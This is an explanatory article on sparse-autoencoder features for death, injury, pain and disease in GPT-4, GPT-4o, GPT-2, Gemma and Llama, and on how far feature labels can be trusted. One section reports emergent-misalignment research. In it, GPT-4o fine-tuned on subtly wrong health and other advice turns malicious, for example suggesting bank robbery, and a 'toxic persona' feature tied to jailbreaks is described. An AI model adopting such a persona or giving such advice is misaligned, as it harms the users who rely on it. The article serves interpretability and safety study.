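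The training passages were only 64 tokens long, or around 50 words, which the researchers suspect is too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behavior. A case report that mentions a fall in its first paragraph and a brain bleed in its last would not fit in one passage, so the dictionary had little chance to learn features that depend on a patient's history.

To measure what the dictionary misses, OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. The model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scores 98.2 percent on a more common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstructions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing them is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. For example, if the model's loss were normally 2.0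 and rose to 12.0 with the activations at zero (invented numbers), a score of 98.2 percent would mean a loss of 2.18. Lowering the loss from 2.18 to 2.0 could take an enormous amount of training.

Both figures are averages over all kinds of text, so they don't show whether medical passages lost more or less than others.

The team also checked whether the dictionary contained features they expected. They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer to each. One task was to tell whether a person is alive. Others involved phrases such as "blood pressure", "side effects" and "mental health". The paper plots the scores, with all the phrases combined into one line, but doesn't discuss the health tasks or identify the best feature for each.

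The task about living people is the paper's closest thing to a test for a death feature, but a high score would be hard to interpret because a feature for the eighteenth century would also be good at predicting who is dead.

### The features OpenAI chose to show

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the dictionary, presents a feature for things being flawed, especially humans. The feature has little to do with bodies, though its label might suggest illness or disability. Its example passages are about parents having bad days, misplaced hope and the corruption of churches. One includes the statement that a piece of software "has warts", which should activate a feature for imperfection rather than one for skin disease, so the label seems right.

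The 2025 conference version of Gao and colleagues' paper prints examples from six more features but doesn't identify the model they come from. Three are hand-picked and labeled as comparisons, ratifications in several languages, and adenosine and dopamine receptors. The receptor feature, 28719, is the closest to medicine. Its passages discuss receptor genes, drugs that act on receptors, and dopamine in various parts of the brain. One randomly chosen passage is about an acetylcholine receptor instead, so the label may be slightly too narrow. Nobody in the passages is ill, and the feature appears to cover a field of research, like Anthropic's "Brain sciences" feature.

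The other three are a random selection and have no labels. Feature 47982 shows how searching a catalog for medical words can mislead. Its ten passages include one about air leaving a user's nose, one about a surgical suture and one about how a brain chemical affects cognition. But most of the rest come from patents and other technical writing, and nine of the ten contain the word "by", as in "connected by the conduit". The feature probably responds to phrases that state how something is done, some of which occur in medical text.

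The paper's text mentions a GPT-4 feature for algebraic rings, a mathematical topic. The team also used attribution to find features for profanity and child sexual content in GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller OpenAI model. The paper treats child sexual content as a category of unsafe text and doesn't examine whether the feature represents a victim. Forcing the profanity feature to negative values made GPT-2 swear much less.

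OpenAI's paper describes no features for body parts, diseases, wounds or deaths. OpenAI's public viewer shows 65,536 of the 16 million GPT-4 features, or about 0.4 percent. If the full dictionary had a thousand features for diseases, a random selection of that size would include about four of them. The absence of a particular disease from the viewer would therefore be very weak evidence that GPT-4 had no feature for it.

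### Feature 5140: God, doctors and the Admiralty

In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison called feature 5140 the most interesting he had found in the viewer. He thought its passages mixed divine approval, advice to tell a doctor which prescriptions you take, and reports to the Admiralty, which used to run Britain's navy.

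Labeling this feature "medication safety" would be wrong, or at least badly incomplete, because it also fires on the passages about God and the navy. Someone who saw only the passages about prescriptions would naturally choose that label, and could even support it with an experiment showing that the feature fires on "tell your doctor about any medicines you take" but not on a recipe for soup.

There are at least two possible explanations for the mixture. The feature might represent one abstract idea, such as answering to an authority, in which case a doctor, God and the Admiralty are all reasonable examples. Or the autoencoder might have put unrelated things into one feature. Testing new sentences could help decide between these. If the idea is authority, the feature should also fire on "notify the tax office of any change of address", but not on a chemist's description of how a prescription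 drug is made. If it fires on the chemist's description but not on the tax office sentence, the second explanation is more likely. Either way, it would be a mistake to count 5140 as a feature for medicine.

I would not assume that this feature is unusual. OpenAI acknowledges that many of its features activate with no clear pattern, or activate on things unrelated to the concept they usually seem to encode. The viewer also shows passages from The Pile instead of the internal data that OpenAI trained the sparse autoencoder on, so passages that would help readers interpret a feature may be missing.

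### Training GPT-4o on bad health advice

A year later, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to study emergent misalignment, an effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and math.

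For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In one example, a user gets nosebleeds after using a sauna. The correct answer recommends a saline spray and seeing a professional. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends taking a daily aspirin beforehand to thin the blood, which would make the bleeding worse.

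The researchers then tested the fine-tuned models on 44 questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers for malicious or illegal content. All the sets of wrong advice caused a similar degree of misalignment, and the correct advice caused none. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, the team trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before chat training. They measured each feature's average strength on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, and numbered the features by how much that strength had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 by adding the feature's direction to the activation at every token. They kept the ten that made the model most misaligned without making more than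 10 percent of its answers incoherent. Steering against these features also made the misaligned models behave better.

| Feature | What activates it, in brief | Some of the tokens it favors |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic speech, dysfunctional relationships | killing, attackers, executions, assault |
| #89 | Satirical bad advice | mission, compose, cycles |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech | fake, pretend |
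| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | magically, idiot, scheme |
| #340 | Sarcastic accounts of what not to do | misuse, prematurely, dishonest |
| #274 | Conflict in fan fiction | punish, creepy, sinister |
| #401 | Mixed fiction and narration | liberated, rehabilitation, rescued |
| #249 | Understatement in fiction | casually, harmless, accident |
| #269 | Scathing reviews | miserable, pathetic, dreadful |
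| #573 | First-person narrative | relish, joy, paradox |

### Killing words and the character who uses them

Feature #10 had the strongest effect. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature and argue that it represents a kind of character, although its top tokens suggest violent death. In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable people, such as wartime airmen joking about the mansions they shot at. In chat logs, it activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One of the top examples asks the model to play a career counselor with no ethics, a role that involves no bodily harm.

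The team tested this interpretation on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones. The feature was stronger on a jailbreak that asks the model to adopt a rule-breaking character than on a harmless prompt about 96 percent of the time. It was stronger on these jailbreaks than on ones that use other tricks, such as claiming to need the information for historical research, 93 percent of the time. If the feature tracked only harmful content, it should have separated the two kinds of jailbreak less reliably.

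Feature #10 also became more active after training on insecure code and on bad advice about math or careers, none of which involve bodily injury. Steering the original model toward the feature made it better at predicting the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting most of the correct answers. This suggests that training strengthens the feature because playing a bad character is an easy way to predict bad advice on any subject.

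Testing feature #10 on a coroner's report, which describes a violent death in a neutral voice, would help show whether it represents character or killing. A character feature should activate weakly on the report and a killing feature strongly. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test, so feature #10 may still represent some violence as well as character.

Several of the other features also respond to text about bodies but are not about bodies. One of the top examples for #89 is a mock exercise class that tells readers to let their tendons spasm and to land squarely on their necks. Its other examples give sarcastic tips on running a hostile workplace and ignoring climate change, so the common element is sarcastic advice. Feature #249, understatement, is more active after training on subtly wrong answers than after training on obviously wrong ones. Bad medical advice often plays down danger,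 but this feature seems to concern how something is said rather than the injury itself.

### What the comparison says about health

In one experiment that mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only when 75 percent of the code was insecure. Feature #10's activation rose in both cases at only 5 percent, before any misalignment showed up on the test questions. But the team generated the two datasets differently, so the gap may not come from the subject of health.

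Training on correct health advice can also reverse misalignment that came from another subject. After insecure code had made a model misaligned, 35 small training steps on this advice left only 0.5 percent of its answers misaligned. It is hard to see how features for illness could repair damage caused by code, but a change in the model's general character would easily explain the result.

These results don't rule out that training on bad health advice changed GPT-4o's medical features. The researchers selected features that could make the model malicious, so they would have excluded a feature for nosebleeds even if it had changed greatly. They also averaged the increases over nine fine-tuned models, only one of which was trained on health. A feature that rose by 8 units in that model and didn't change in the others would have an average increase of about 0.9, and would rank below a feature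 that rose by 1 unit in all nine. The paper doesn't describe the nine features that increased more than #10. One could look for changes in medical features by comparing the model trained on wrong health advice with the one trained on correct health advice, since both were trained on the same questions.

Researchers outside OpenAI have since found the same pattern in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared features before and after harmful fine-tuning in four models with public weights. The features that grew stronger concerned jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering an aligned model with a single feature caused misalignment in up to 62 percent of its answers. The team also searched a million web documents for the text most closely tied to these features and found recurring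 stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. People presumably get hurt in many of those stories, but the features seem more related to the villains than to the people they hurt.

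## Death and injury features in the open catalogs for GPT-2, Gemma and Llama

Anyone can download OpenAI's GPT-2, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, along with their dictionaries, and run a new sentence through them to see which features fire. Outsiders can't do this with Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, because Anthropic and OpenAI kept the models behind those catalogs private. Neuronpedia hosts catalogs for all three open models. The features below are a sample from the Neuronpedia catalogs, so they don't show how many death or injury features a model has.

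### The four suites

The oldest suite covers GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Joseph Bloom trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each of its layers. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 autoencoders for Gemma 2. These have over 30 million features in total, though they expect many of the features to overlap. The work took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

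In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2*, a successor to *Gemma Scope* for the Gemma 3 models. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University made *Llama Scope*.

| Suite | Model | Layers covered | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | All | 24,576 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 26 layers | All | 16,384 to about 1 million |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, 42 layers | All | 16,384 to about 1 million |
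| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 9, 20, 31 | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B, 46 layers | 10, 22, 34 | 131,072 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Include 7, 13 and 22 of the 1B model | 16,384 to 262,144 for the 1B model |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | All | 32,768 and about 131,000 |

Most of these dictionaries are much smaller than Anthropic's. If the relationship between concept frequency and dictionary size found in Claude 3 Sonnet holds for these models, a dictionary of 16,384 features has an even chance of including a concept that comes up once in about 16,000 tokens. Death comes up often enough that a feature for it is likely, but most diseases are too rare.

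### Three features to start with

Feature 18815 of GPT-2's layer 0 has two labels, "words related to death or dying" from GPT-3.5 Turbo and "references to the concept of dying" from GPT-4o mini. Neuronpedia also lists the output tokens that the feature's direction favors most, which are "dying", with a score of 3.79, followed by "Dying", "die", "dies" and "died". The feature is active on 0.015 percent of tokens (its density), or about one in 6,700.

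The first label is better. This dictionary reads the activation before GPT-2's first layer, when it contains only the token and its position in the text, so the feature can't distinguish "a dying man" from "a dying battery". Its other top tokens include "starving", "fading" and "surviving", which look like "dying", although "surviving" means nearly the opposite.

Feature 4611 of layer 3, "medical diagnoses", could in principle respond to a situation and not just a word, because by that layer each token's activation can include information from earlier words. Its top tokens are mostly forms of "diagnose", along with "Symptoms", "Patients" and "abetes", the end of "diabetes". Testing it on "The doctor told her it was lupus", which describes a diagnosis without using the word, and "The mechanic diagnosed a faulty pump", which uses the word outside medicine, would help show whether it responds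 to the word or the situation.

Llama feature 44185, in the last layer (31), is labeled "events related to death and injury". A feature's direction in that layer acts almost directly on the choice of the next token. This feature favors "pronounced", "later", "died", "declared" and "succ", which could begin "succumbed". These tokens all fit news reports of someone being pronounced dead or later dying in hospital. But five of its top ten tokens are forms or fragments of "pronounce", so the feature may mark little more than the point where "pronounced dead" is about to appear.

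The evidence for the features below is again labels and favored tokens, without top examples. Favored tokens can be a poor guide to what activates a feature. Arad and colleagues' hair feature, for example, made the model write about hair but did not activate on the word.

### Body parts

| Feature | Label, shortened where long | Some favored tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | References to body parts and sensory organs | hands, eyes, words |
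| GPT-2, layer 8, 5127 | Physical injuries and medical conditions of the hands, feet and neck | shoulders, thighs, limbs, torso |
| Llama, layer 11, 1012 | Specific body parts and biological terms | endencies, akens, ODB |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 12, 10366 | Anatomical terms related to hand structure and movement | finger, thumb, toes |
| Llama, layer 15, 8324 | References to body parts and emotions | nar, /body, plate, Gallagher |
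| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24, 8146 | Anatomical references related to the human body | region, muscles, bones, area |

The GPT-2 feature's label seems wrong, because all ten of its top tokens are body parts rather than injuries. A second label, from GPT-4o mini, includes the word "conjunctions". Perhaps the feature fires on the "and" in a phrase such as "cuts to his hands and", where another body part is likely to follow. If so, it should fire just as strongly on lists of body parts in text that isn't about injury, such as a massage manual.

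The layer 24 feature in Gemma also seems to concern the next token, since "region" and "area" often follow the name of a body part, as in "the neck region". The tokens favored by the two Llama features have almost nothing to do with the features' labels, so the labels are the only evidence of what these features represent. The labels could still be right, because at least half of Llama's layers process the activation after the layers where these features are found.

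### Wounds

| Feature | Label, shortened where long | Some favored tokens | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | Words related to physical injuries | injury, injured, jury, concussion | 0.014% |
| GPT-2, layer 5, 8662 | Mentions of physical injuries or risk of harm | inflicted, incurred, sustained, suffered | 0.029% |
| GPT-2, layer 6, 4148 | Body parts that have suffered some form of physical injury | inflicted, wounds, tissue, wrists, abdomen | 0.297% |
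| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7, 14395 | Wound healing and care | erful, letters in small capitals | 0.005% |
| Llama, layer 17, 75524 | Phrases related to injury and medical conditions | critical, grave, vital, Bauer | 0.007% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat, layer 20, 50110 | Terms related to injuries and wounds | wounds, wound, blessures, lacer | 0.023% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22, 3417 | Medical treatment involving injuries and their severity | injuries, wounds, injured, lacer | 0.492% |

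The layer 0 feature is again about a word. It favors "jury" without a space in front, presumably because GPT-2 sometimes splits "injury" into pieces. By layer 5, the favored tokens are verbs used with injuries. The same verbs describe other misfortunes, as when companies incur debts or sustain losses, so a sentence about a bankrupt airline would be a good test of whether the feature is specific to injury.

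Feature 4148 is the closest in this sample to a feature for bodily injury. Its top tokens include both injuries and the body parts where they occur, and it is active about ten times as often as feature 8662. Comparing its activation on "She wore a bracelet on her wrist" and "She broke her wrist" could show whether it responds to the injury. If both sentences activate it equally, it is an anatomy feature and its label is misleading.

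The two later Gemma 2 features cover much the same subject, but the one in the 2B model is active about 21 times as often. Its dictionary is an eighth of the size, so feature splitting may explain part of the difference, though the models differ too. In Llama, "critical" and "grave" would fit a hospital's report on a patient, but "Bauer" has the same score of 0.06. The only evidence for the Gemma 3 feature is its label.

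### Pain

Feature 11408 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B favors "pain", "painful" and the French, Dutch and German words for pain. Its label from GPT-4o mini concerns chronic pain and the effects of medication. Its label from Gemini 2.0 Flash is "physical suffering", and its label from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is "pain and suffering".

No drug appears among the top tokens, so the broader labels seem to fit better. But the Gemini labels came from a method called "acts-logits", and the name suggests that the labeling model is given the top tokens as well as the activating text. If so, agreement between those labels and the tokens doesn't independently confirm the labels. The three labels also differ on whether pain includes grief or humiliation. Testing the feature on "It pained him to sell the house" would help answer that.

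### Disease

In the 27B version of Gemma 2, feature 116054 of layer 34 favors "sick", "illness" and a Chinese word for falling ill. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled it as sentences about people who are ill or need treatment, while o4-mini labeled it as words that signal health risks or severity, including mortality percentages. A table of death rates that mentions no patients would activate the feature if o4-mini's label is right, but not if Claude's is.

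Feature 14979, in layer 24 of the 2B model, has the label "terms related to cancers and their associated factors or treatments". Its top ten tokens include "pancreatic", "breast", "ovarian", "lung" and fragments such as "Hodg", which begins "Hodgkin", but not the word "cancer". The feature seems to prepare the model to name a particular kind of cancer. Its density is 0.640 percent, or about one token in 156, so it could be active throughout a passage about a tumor.

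Labelers can also disagree about whether a feature concerns illness or a style of writing. One Claude model labeled a layer 31 feature in Gemma 2 9B as medical terminology in academic documents, another as case reports and patient histories, and GPT-5 as case-report language about respiratory conditions. Text in which someone tells a friend about a bad cough would fit none of these labels well, but it might still activate a feature for lung disease.

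### Dying

| Feature | Label, shortened where long | Some favored tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 5 | People passing away or dying | tragically, retire, prematurely, peacefully |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7, 5286 | References to dying or death | dies, dying, died, mourir |
| GPT-2, layer 8, 77 | Individuals being killed in various types of incidents | infancy, childbirth, lieu, vain, gunfire |
| GPT-2, layer 8, 17931 | Someone passing away or dying | tragically, aged, peacefully, mysteriously |
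| Gemma 2 2B, layer 11, 2051 | Death, dying, and terminal conditions | dying, hospice, gallows, mourir |
| Gemma 3 27B chat, layer 16, 4522 | Beyond death | enzione, voice, ED |
| Llama, layer 29, 12420 | Various forms of death and associated themes | death, deaths, demise |
| Gemma 2 9B chat, layer 31, 15624 | Causes and consequences of death | death, died, muerte, morte |

Feature 77's top tokens are "infancy", "childbirth", "lieu", "pursuit", "relation", "vain", "captivity", "accordance", "situ" and "gunfire", all of which can follow the word "in". It can look like a feature for violent death because people die in infancy, in childbirth and in gunfire, but "in lieu" and "in accordance" have nothing to do with dying. The feature probably fires on "in" after a verb such as "killed" and promotes words that can follow "in", especially ways to die. A search for "killed" would find it, but a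 reader couldn't tell from the label alone that the preposition is involved.

Features 77 and 17931 also suggest that GPT-2 distinguishes being killed from passing away. Feature 17931 has obituary vocabulary, such as "aged" and "peacefully". The two features come from separate dictionaries, so they don't show a single dictionary splitting the subject in two. The layer 5 feature also favors "retire" and "retirement", perhaps because dying and retiring are both ways to leave a job or a public role.

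Gemma's feature 2051 may represent death in general. The words associated with it include "gallows" and "hospice", which have little in common except that people die there, as well as the French verb for dying and the stem of the Russian one. The feature is active on about one token in 330, which seems too often for a feature specific to gallows or hospices.

Only its label connects the Gemma 3 feature to death, and the label is doubtful. Neuronpedia lists no score for the label, and the feature's favored tokens are unrelated to death. The feature's rounded density is 0.000 percent, which means it fired on fewer than about 610 of the roughly 122 million tokens in Neuronpedia's sample.

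### Corpses and burial

Feature 2763 in GPT-2's layer 2 favors "coffin", "corpse", "ashes", "heap", and the fragments "carc" and "crem", which begin "carcass" and "cremation". Its label, "references to dead bodies or corpses", covers humans and presumably animals. This range of words is surprising for such an early layer, but the words appear in similar contexts, so GPT-2 could have stored them close together from the start.

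Gemma 2 2B has one burial feature in an early layer and two in later layers. The top ten tokens for feature 10059 in layer 5 are all forms or fragments of "bury" and "burial", so it might well also activate on text unrelated to death, such as a dog burying a bone or an error buried in a spreadsheet. Feature 2326 in layer 15 promotes "funeral", "grieving", "mourners" and "family", which relate more to the ceremony and the people attending it. Feature 2022 in layer 16 promotes words for places and procedures, including "burial", "cemetery" and "Mortuary". The tokens it suppresses most include "regenerated", "conceive" and "incarnation", so its direction seems to point away from words about new life as well as toward words about burial.

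### Mourning

The features for grief in Gemma 2 2B are harder to separate from related concepts. Feature 9193 in layer 12 is labeled "terms related to grief and loss", but its top tokens are "death" and "funeral", and "mourning" is last of the ten, so "death and funerals" would be at least as good a label.

GPT-4o mini labels feature 14224 in layer 13 as concerning loss within families. The tokens it promotes most include "mourning", "grieving" and "solace", but also "inherits" and "inherit". The last two could come from wills or from computer code, where one class inherits from another. In layer 21, feature 12988 promotes "loved", "relatives", "close" and "dear". Its label includes grief, but none of its top tokens refer to grief. The feature may respond wherever "loved ones" is a likely phrase. Testing it on a wedding invitation would show whether it also responds when nobody has died.

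### From words to situations

In Gemma 2 2B, the features for burial and dying seem to move from words toward situations in later layers. Burial goes from "bury" in layer 5 to "mourners" in layer 15, and dying goes from forms of "die" in layer 7 to "hospice" in layer 11. But the later features for pain, wounds and death go back to favoring forms of a single word. Early and late features can both list "death" as a favored word, but for different reasons. An early feature can favor it because the feature's direction still resembles the token "death" that activated it, while a late feature can favor it because the model predicts that "death" comes next, perhaps from a passage that never used the word.

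A better test measures how many different tokens activate a feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia, a family of open models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They took each feature's top examples and calculated the entropy of its activation across tokens:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

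Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i, and the base of the logarithm only sets the unit. A feature that fires only on "dying" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activation equally among "dying", "hospice", "gallows" and "funeral" has an entropy of 2 bits.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so features in later layers were less tied to single tokens. This supports the pattern in Gemma's burial features, though Heap and colleagues caution that entropy is not a direct measure of abstraction. A feature for the word "die" in four languages could have an entropy of 2 bits without firing on a drowning described in other words.

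### How little a good label score proves

The same study's main result weakens the case for relying on labels. The team trained autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each autoencoder. The researchers then highlighted tokens in new passages, correctly in some and incorrectly in others, and a language model tried to identify the correct highlights using the label.

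The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers in the largest model and differed more in the smallest. As a control, the team gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. The labels therefore described something real, but in the random models it can't have been knowledge learned in training.

This is probably because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. An autoencoder can find a feature in such a network for the word "dying", and a correct label for that feature will predict new activations very well. A death feature can therefore score highly even if the model has learned nothing about death. Entropy did distinguish the trained models from the random ones, since features of the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer.

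Top examples can also show that a label has the wrong emphasis. Stanford NLP hosts a page for a concept labeled "references to medical or scientific measurements and effects". Most of its nine strongest passages make a comparison, which the label doesn't mention. One compares the metabolic rate of Drogon, a fictional dragon, to that of large birds, and others compare grammar to laboratory precision and card games to drug absorption. The page doesn't name the model or the method, so this may not be a sparse autoencoder feature, but the label of one could mislead someone looking for medical features in the same way.

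### Would a second dictionary find the same features?

The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on the random weights it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which determines those weights. With 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as the model's own list of concepts.

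Some disagreement between dictionaries is harmless. Suppose a model represents wounds and illnesses in a plane, and one dictionary has a feature along each axis, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A second dictionary might instead have features along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The closest pairs have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, so no feature in one dictionary matches a feature in the other, but both sets of features span the same plane.

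Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar counterpart in an independently trained autoencoder. The unstable features, those unlikely to reappear, were concentrated in regions of activation space that were reproducible. They had little effect on reconstruction or prediction, which depended mostly on the stable features, and they mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular spellings.

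By that standard, a common feature such as Gemma's pain feature is more likely to be stable than Llama's feature 75524, which fires on one token in 14,000. There is also some informal evidence that GPT-2's passing-away feature is stable. The versions in layer 5 and in the separate layer 8 dictionary share six of their ten top tokens, including the unexplained fragments "psychiat" and "intest", but nobody has published a stability estimate for either feature.

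A catalog can also go out of date when developers train the model further. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of logical reasoning and applied the same Gemma Scope 2 dictionary before and after. In layer 22, the activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.960, but the feature strengths had a similarity of only 0.557. A label written for the original model may therefore be a poor guide to when the feature fires in a customized chatbot.

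### A death feature that misses some deaths

Absorption is a more specific risk to the features in these catalogs. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found, for example, that a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S failed on particular words because a more specific feature had taken them over. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives an example based on meaning. Everything about India is also about Asia, so an autoencoder may learn one feature for India and another for "Asia except India".

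The same could happen with murder and death, since every murder is a death. As an invented example, let the first number in an activation represent death and the second represent murder. "He died of pneumonia" gives (1, 0), and a sentence about a murder gives (1, 1). *looking for feature absorption automatically*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out encoder weights that produce absorption in a case like this:

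| Feature | Encoder | Direction | Strength on (1, 0) | Strength on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "death" | (1, −1), offset 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| "murder" | (1, 1), offset −1 | (1, 1) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The autoencoder reconstructs both sentences perfectly with one active feature each. With a clean "death" feature and a clean "murder" feature, the second sentence would need two. Training rewards sparsity, so it favors a "death" feature that doesn't fire on murders. No information about death is lost, because the "murder" direction includes it. But someone reading the catalog sees a "death" feature with flawless top examples and no sign that it misses murders.

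Nobody seems to have published a test for absorption in death features. For first letters, researchers can check the spelling of every word, so they know exactly where the feature should fire. The LessWrong post tried to find absorption without known answers by looking for features that have similar effects but never fire together, but this didn't work well. Death is easier to test than most abstract concepts. One could collect passages about deaths from many causes, train a classifier on the raw activations, and look for passages that the classifier correctly identifies as being about death while the "death" feature stays at zero. If another feature is active there and its direction is similar to the classifier's, it has probably absorbed the case.

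Neuronpedia also lists a set of "Matryoshka" autoencoders for *Gemma-2-2B*, which David Chanin released in April 2025. In this design, a small group of features has to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which discourages general features from failing to activate on cases that more specific features cover. Running the same list of deaths through a Matryoshka autoencoder and a Gemma Scope one would show how much these gaps matter.

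### Steering, and what the catalogs are good for

If a feature represents death, turning it up should make the model write about death. *AxBench* (2025) compared this kind of steering, using Gemma Scope features, with simpler methods. A language model graded each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the chosen concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. A fluent pancake recipe that only hints at death might get 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any grade makes the overall score zero, so a page that only repeats the word "death" would fail because it would get 0 for fluency.

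Asking the model to include the concept and fine-tuning it both worked better than steering with a feature. The benchmark also tested detection on 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat the autoencoder. According to Peng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced after this and similar results that it would give autoencoder research a lower priority. The team still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

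Poor choice of features may explain part of the steering result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, ignored Neuronpedia's labels and matched Gemma Scope features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts. Their matching score combines precision, the share of a feature's activations that are on posts with the tag, and recall, the share of tagged posts on which it fires. In its basic form, before an adjustment for how common the tag is, the score is

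F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

A "death" feature that fires only on deaths but misses 40 percent of them would score 2 / (1 + 1/0.6) = 0.75, so this method penalizes absorption, which a list of top examples can't do. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Their features came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, though prompting did better. They kept only 50 feature-tag pairs per run and first discarded features with little effect on the output, so the result shows that well-chosen features can steer, but it is much weaker evidence about an arbitrary feature with "death" in its label.

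Peng and colleagues argue for using autoencoders to discover concepts. Their argument applies to steering as well as detection, since the benchmark names every concept in advance. They expect simpler methods to do better at detection because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, and prompting to do better at steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions. An autoencoder adds a list of concepts that researchers can rank, for instance by how well each predicts a health outcome.

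The sample above gives this argument some support. Few people would have thought to train a classifier for "killed in" or for the point just before "pronounced dead", or guessed that GPT-2 has one feature for obituary vocabulary and another for incidents. But these are still hypotheses about what the features do, and each needs to be tested on text like the wedding invitation, the bankrupt airline or the massage manual before it counts as a finding about the model.

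By 2026, Neuronpedia's menu also listed natural language autoencoders, a "Jacobian Lens" and an "Assistant Axis" as new. Natural language autoencoders could be the most relevant here if, as their name suggests, they turn activations into descriptions in words, because a description could include whose arm is broken, which a single feature strength can't show. None of the death or injury entries above includes results from these tools. The newer labels by GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models on some pages are more detailed than the old ones, but they are still guesses about what activates the feature.

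## Body features in drawings, photographs and X-rays

A feature that seems to represent wounds in a text-only test may only represent the word "wound" and the words that often appear near it. A photograph of a cut arm contains no words, so a feature that fires on both the photograph and a written description of the cut must respond to something the two have in common. Researchers have tried this with photographs, drawings made of typed characters and medical scans, but the images have seldom shown an injured person.

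### Photographs and a dictionary made from text

Models that accept pictures typically use a vision encoder, a network that divides an image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. After a conversion step, these lists enter the language model alongside the tokens of the user's message. Researchers can therefore apply a sparse autoencoder trained on text to the language model's activations for a picture and check whether the picture activates features learned from text.

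Anthropic trained its sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet only on text, but the four features whose specificity Templeton and colleagues measured also fired on matching images. Only one of the four, "brain sciences", was connected with the body. The team also tested a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and filtered out features that fire on almost any picture. Of all the features left, the bridge feature was the most active. The next most active were two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco, and one for landmarks and nature trails.

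A more abstract example is a feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It fired on images of hidden cameras and audio recorders, and of jewelry with a USB drive inside. These objects look nothing like code, so the common element seems to be secret access. The feature also fired on advertisements for keyloggers, but that is less surprising because an advertisement may contain readable text.

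The team picked its images by hand, so they show that such matches happen but not how often. The paper describes no picture of an injury, a sick person or a corpse. A harm feature that behaved like the backdoor feature would presumably fire on a photograph of a stabbing, but that is a guess.

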